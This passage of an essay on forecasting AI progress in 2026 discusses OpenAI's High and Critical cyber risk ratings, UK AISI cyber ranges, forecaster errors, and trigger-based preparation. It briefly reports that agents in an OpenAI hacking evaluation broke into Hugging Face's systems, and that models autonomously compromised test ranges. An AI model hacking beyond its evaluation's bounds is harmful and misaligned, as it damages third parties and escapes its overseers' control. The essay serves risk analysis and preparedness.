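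OpenAI's risk ratings changed quickly too. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as "High" in hacking ability. In August it said it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for the model Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

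About seven months passed between OpenAI's announcements of the High and Critical ratings. OpenAI decides when to announce a rating, so the gap between the abilities themselves may have been longer or shorter. But an organisation that started a 12-month programme in response to the High rating would still have had about five months left when OpenAI announced the Critical rating.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, but at least some of this preparation came after damage had been done. It paused some of its training for two weeks after agents in one of its hacking evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

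### Wrong forecasts and ignored ones

Better forecasting would have helped AISI, but it can't help people who don't act on the forecasts they already have. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026)). After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to keep tested backups, fix flaws within hours, and disconnect old systems they can't maintain. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*).

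One way to tell the two failures apart is to ask whether a correct forecast would have changed what anyone did. A company that loses its customer records through a server it was told to disconnect years ago would probably have lost them even with a correct forecast. AISI might have designed a harder range if it had correctly forecast progress. It kept raising its forecasts all year, and progress was still faster than it expected, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

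Organisations could now repeat the second mistake with a new forecast. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, to reach this level during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If an organisation starts a 12-month programme in December 2026, such models could have been available for most of a year by the time it finishes.

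### What it costs to expect too much

Overestimates can be expensive too. The largest bets on fast progress are commercial. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, estimates that the large technology companies are investing perhaps $600 billion in AI this year, and that their data centres will have to bring in about that much revenue every year to earn a good return. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were on track for annualised revenue of just over $200 billion by December. If useful abilities arrive several years late, investors could lose far more than any government has spent on AI safety.

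Preparing for something that doesn't happen can also leave people short of what they still need. A country that had followed Geoffrey Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists would now have too few. Such preparation also uses up limited attention, because a regulator's few technical staff can't study hacking while they are drafting rules about something else.

Lost credibility is harder to measure. If an official warns that agents will empty bank accounts by next summer and they don't, banks may pay less attention to the official's next warning, even if it is right. People who made no forecast may also treat one wrong forecast as evidence against the whole subject.

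Rules can go wrong even when the forecast date is right, because the ability may arrive in a different form. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes an AI industry that once aimed at general intelligence and has narrowed to programming and AI research. A law that applied only to systems as capable as people at most jobs might not cover a system that is far better than people at programming and poor at nearly everything else. OpenAI's abandoned rating for persuasion is a small example of the same problem, since the company dropped the category before it had to apply the upper levels.

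These losses are reasons to start with preparations that are useful in many futures. Tested backups also protect a hospital against human criminals and burst pipes, so the hospital loses little if capable agents come late. A licensing scheme for one kind of model is much less useful if that kind never appears.

### Fast abilities and slow effects

How much preparation is worthwhile also depends on how quickly new abilities affect the world. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as expecting the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades. Narayanan points to the slow spread of new products and to a "big gap between models and products", and argues that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

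Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't depend on models being weak. Interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5, which they found strange. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they ask how reliable people's evidence can be if one product update changes their view of AI's whole future. By the same reasoning, an impressive model like Astra doesn't refute them. Rapid adoption is the evidence that could count against them, and there are some signs of it. Wiblin calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% over the six months to July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that buying a tool is an early stage of adoption, and that companies take much longer to reorganise their work around it.

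Gary Marcus and Ramez Naam put more weight on the models' own limits, Marcus on open-ended tasks and Naam on reliability in real work. The best reply to both is that agents have finished a few very large programming projects, and that success on tasks that take several hours has risen quickly, even inside OpenAI.

Ege Erdil is harder to group with those who expect slow change, because he expects AI to learn many tasks it can't do now. He therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor partly about what AI will be able to do, and with those who forecast the fastest change more about how long it will take.

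In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that a company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by only 25%. Some forecasters she considers more bullish than herself thought 10% was too high. By March, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, it seemed about right to her again. She still thought full automation was much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026, but she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out for 2026.

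Vasco Grilo replied under her post that most e-mails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write their own, which would be surprising if agents could do most one-hour jobs. The reasons given are that time horizons vary greatly between kinds of work, that reliability matters, and that real tasks come bundled together. For example, an assistant who answers a customer may also have to remember what a colleague promised that customer last week.

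Kokotajlo's case for fast effects depends less on ordinary offices adopting AI. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up its own development inside one company, which doesn't have to wait for customers or regulators to change their habits. His group has since moved the dates later but kept the mechanism. The disagreement is over whether general intelligence can be developed in an "ivory tower", a phrase from the subtitle of *Lab vs. Life*. If a system has to learn from years of use in real businesses, slow adoption will delay its abilities as well as its effects.

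Wiblin objects that even inside an AI company, programming is only part of AI research, and it takes up less of the staff's time as AI does more of the programming. Automation of the messy, long-running work that remains could lag behind by many years. METR found that models designed no useful new tests of AI, which is consistent with this objection but concerns only one kind of research task.

The slow view seems strongest for effects that need many organisations to change, such as a fall in demand for accountants. It seems weaker for crime, because attackers don't need a regulator's approval or a staff training programme. The Jakarta Post reports that attackers using AI have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. If attackers adopt new tools at once, hospitals' slow adoption of new defences increases the danger. The size of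 that danger today is uncertain, because Zero Energy did not test whether a model could get past a capable security team.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Registering forecasts makes errors visible early. Cotra had published her median and her 20th and 80th percentiles, so she could tell within eight weeks that her software forecast was too low. Her case suggests that registration helps people learn from mistakes, but it doesn't show that registered forecasts are more accurate to begin with.

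There is somewhat better evidence for giving recent data more weight. It would have improved Cotra's software forecast, and AISI's 4.7-month estimate fit the next models better than its 8-month estimate. But both examples come from a period when progress was speeding up, and the rule would have done badly just before a slowdown. The rule also applies to data, not to the public's reaction to the latest release. Wiblin notes that GPT-5 was on the existing trend even though the public treated it as a flop. People who expected slower progress because of GPT-5 turned out to be wrong when Opus 4.5 was released a few months later.

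Cotra thinks her 80th percentile in particular should have been higher, and the Hypermind forecasts for MATH had the same fault. Forecasters can widen the upper tail by asking what would happen if the fastest recent growth continued. This would have raised Cotra's 80th percentile, but not as far as the horizon she expected by March, so the tail should allow for even faster growth. But a very wide range doesn't help someone who has to choose a date. Forecasters can check the width against their record, since only about one outcome in five should exceed an 80th percentile.

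Forecasting several linked milestones can reveal a change of pace before the most serious one arrives. AISI's ranges are an example. Before April no public model had completed The Last Ones, and a model released five months later could solve Zero Energy. Someone who had forecast only the harder range would have had no earlier result to learn from. The milestones need to be far enough apart, unlike Cotra's two video tasks, and should cover what people do with models as well as what models can do. For the hospital, the series might run from a model solving a range, to criminals using a model against a small business, to an attack on another hospital. This remedy is supported mostly by common sense, and also by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that some hypothetical results changed superforecasters' minds while others hardly did.

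Tying action to an observed trigger means that nobody has to predict the date. OpenAI's Critical threshold worked in this way, because evidence about Astra led to stronger safeguards and a delay. But the trigger has to come early enough for the preparation to be finished in time:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If agents become dangerous to the hospital at a time horizon of 40 hours, and its defences take 12 months to put in place, it should start work when horizons reach 5 hours if they double every four months, or about 12 hours if they double every seven. A hospital that expects seven-month doublings and gets four-month ones will start too late. It will reach its 12-hour trigger in month 7 and finish in month 19, about five months after agents become dangerous. If it had planned to start on a fixed date in month 12, it would have been exposed for about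 ten months. The trigger halves the exposure, but the hospital still needs a forecast to set it.

A trigger also needs a measurement that will still work on more capable models. AISI could not calculate a horizon for the newest models it tested without limiting how many tokens they could use, so a rule based on a horizon measured without that limit might never take effect. Using several measures, such as a horizon, a cyber range and reports of real attacks, and starting the work when any one of them meets the trigger is safer. Someone other than the company selling the model should judge whether a trigger has been reached.

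Revising forecasts on a schedule protects forecasters from both neglect and overreaction. The National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, which suggests that a yearly review is too slow. But three months is too short to tell from a single model whether growth has sped up. In that time, a horizon that doubles every four months becomes only 25% longer than one that doubles every seven, and the uncertainty about a single model's horizon is much larger than that. AISI revised its forecasts repeatedly and they were still too low. When several revisions in a row go the same way, the forecaster should change the assumed growth rate as well as the latest predicted date.

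How much earlier a forecast should move depends on how far away its date is. If horizons double every four months instead of every seven, a date seven months away should move by three months, one 24 months away by about ten, and one seven years away by three years. Subtracting ten months from all of them would put the nearest date in the past and give the furthest less than a third of the correction it needs. A fixed shift would also make forecasts worse in subjects where people have expected too much, such as robotics and public concern about AI, and for forecasters who have already corrected themselves.

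People can also apply a fixed correction more than once without noticing. If an analyst, a manager and a minister each take ten months off a 30-month forecast to be safe, the minister will believe that models already have the ability. They can avoid this by passing on the analyst's full range of dates unchanged and letting whoever pays for the preparations choose which percentile to plan for.
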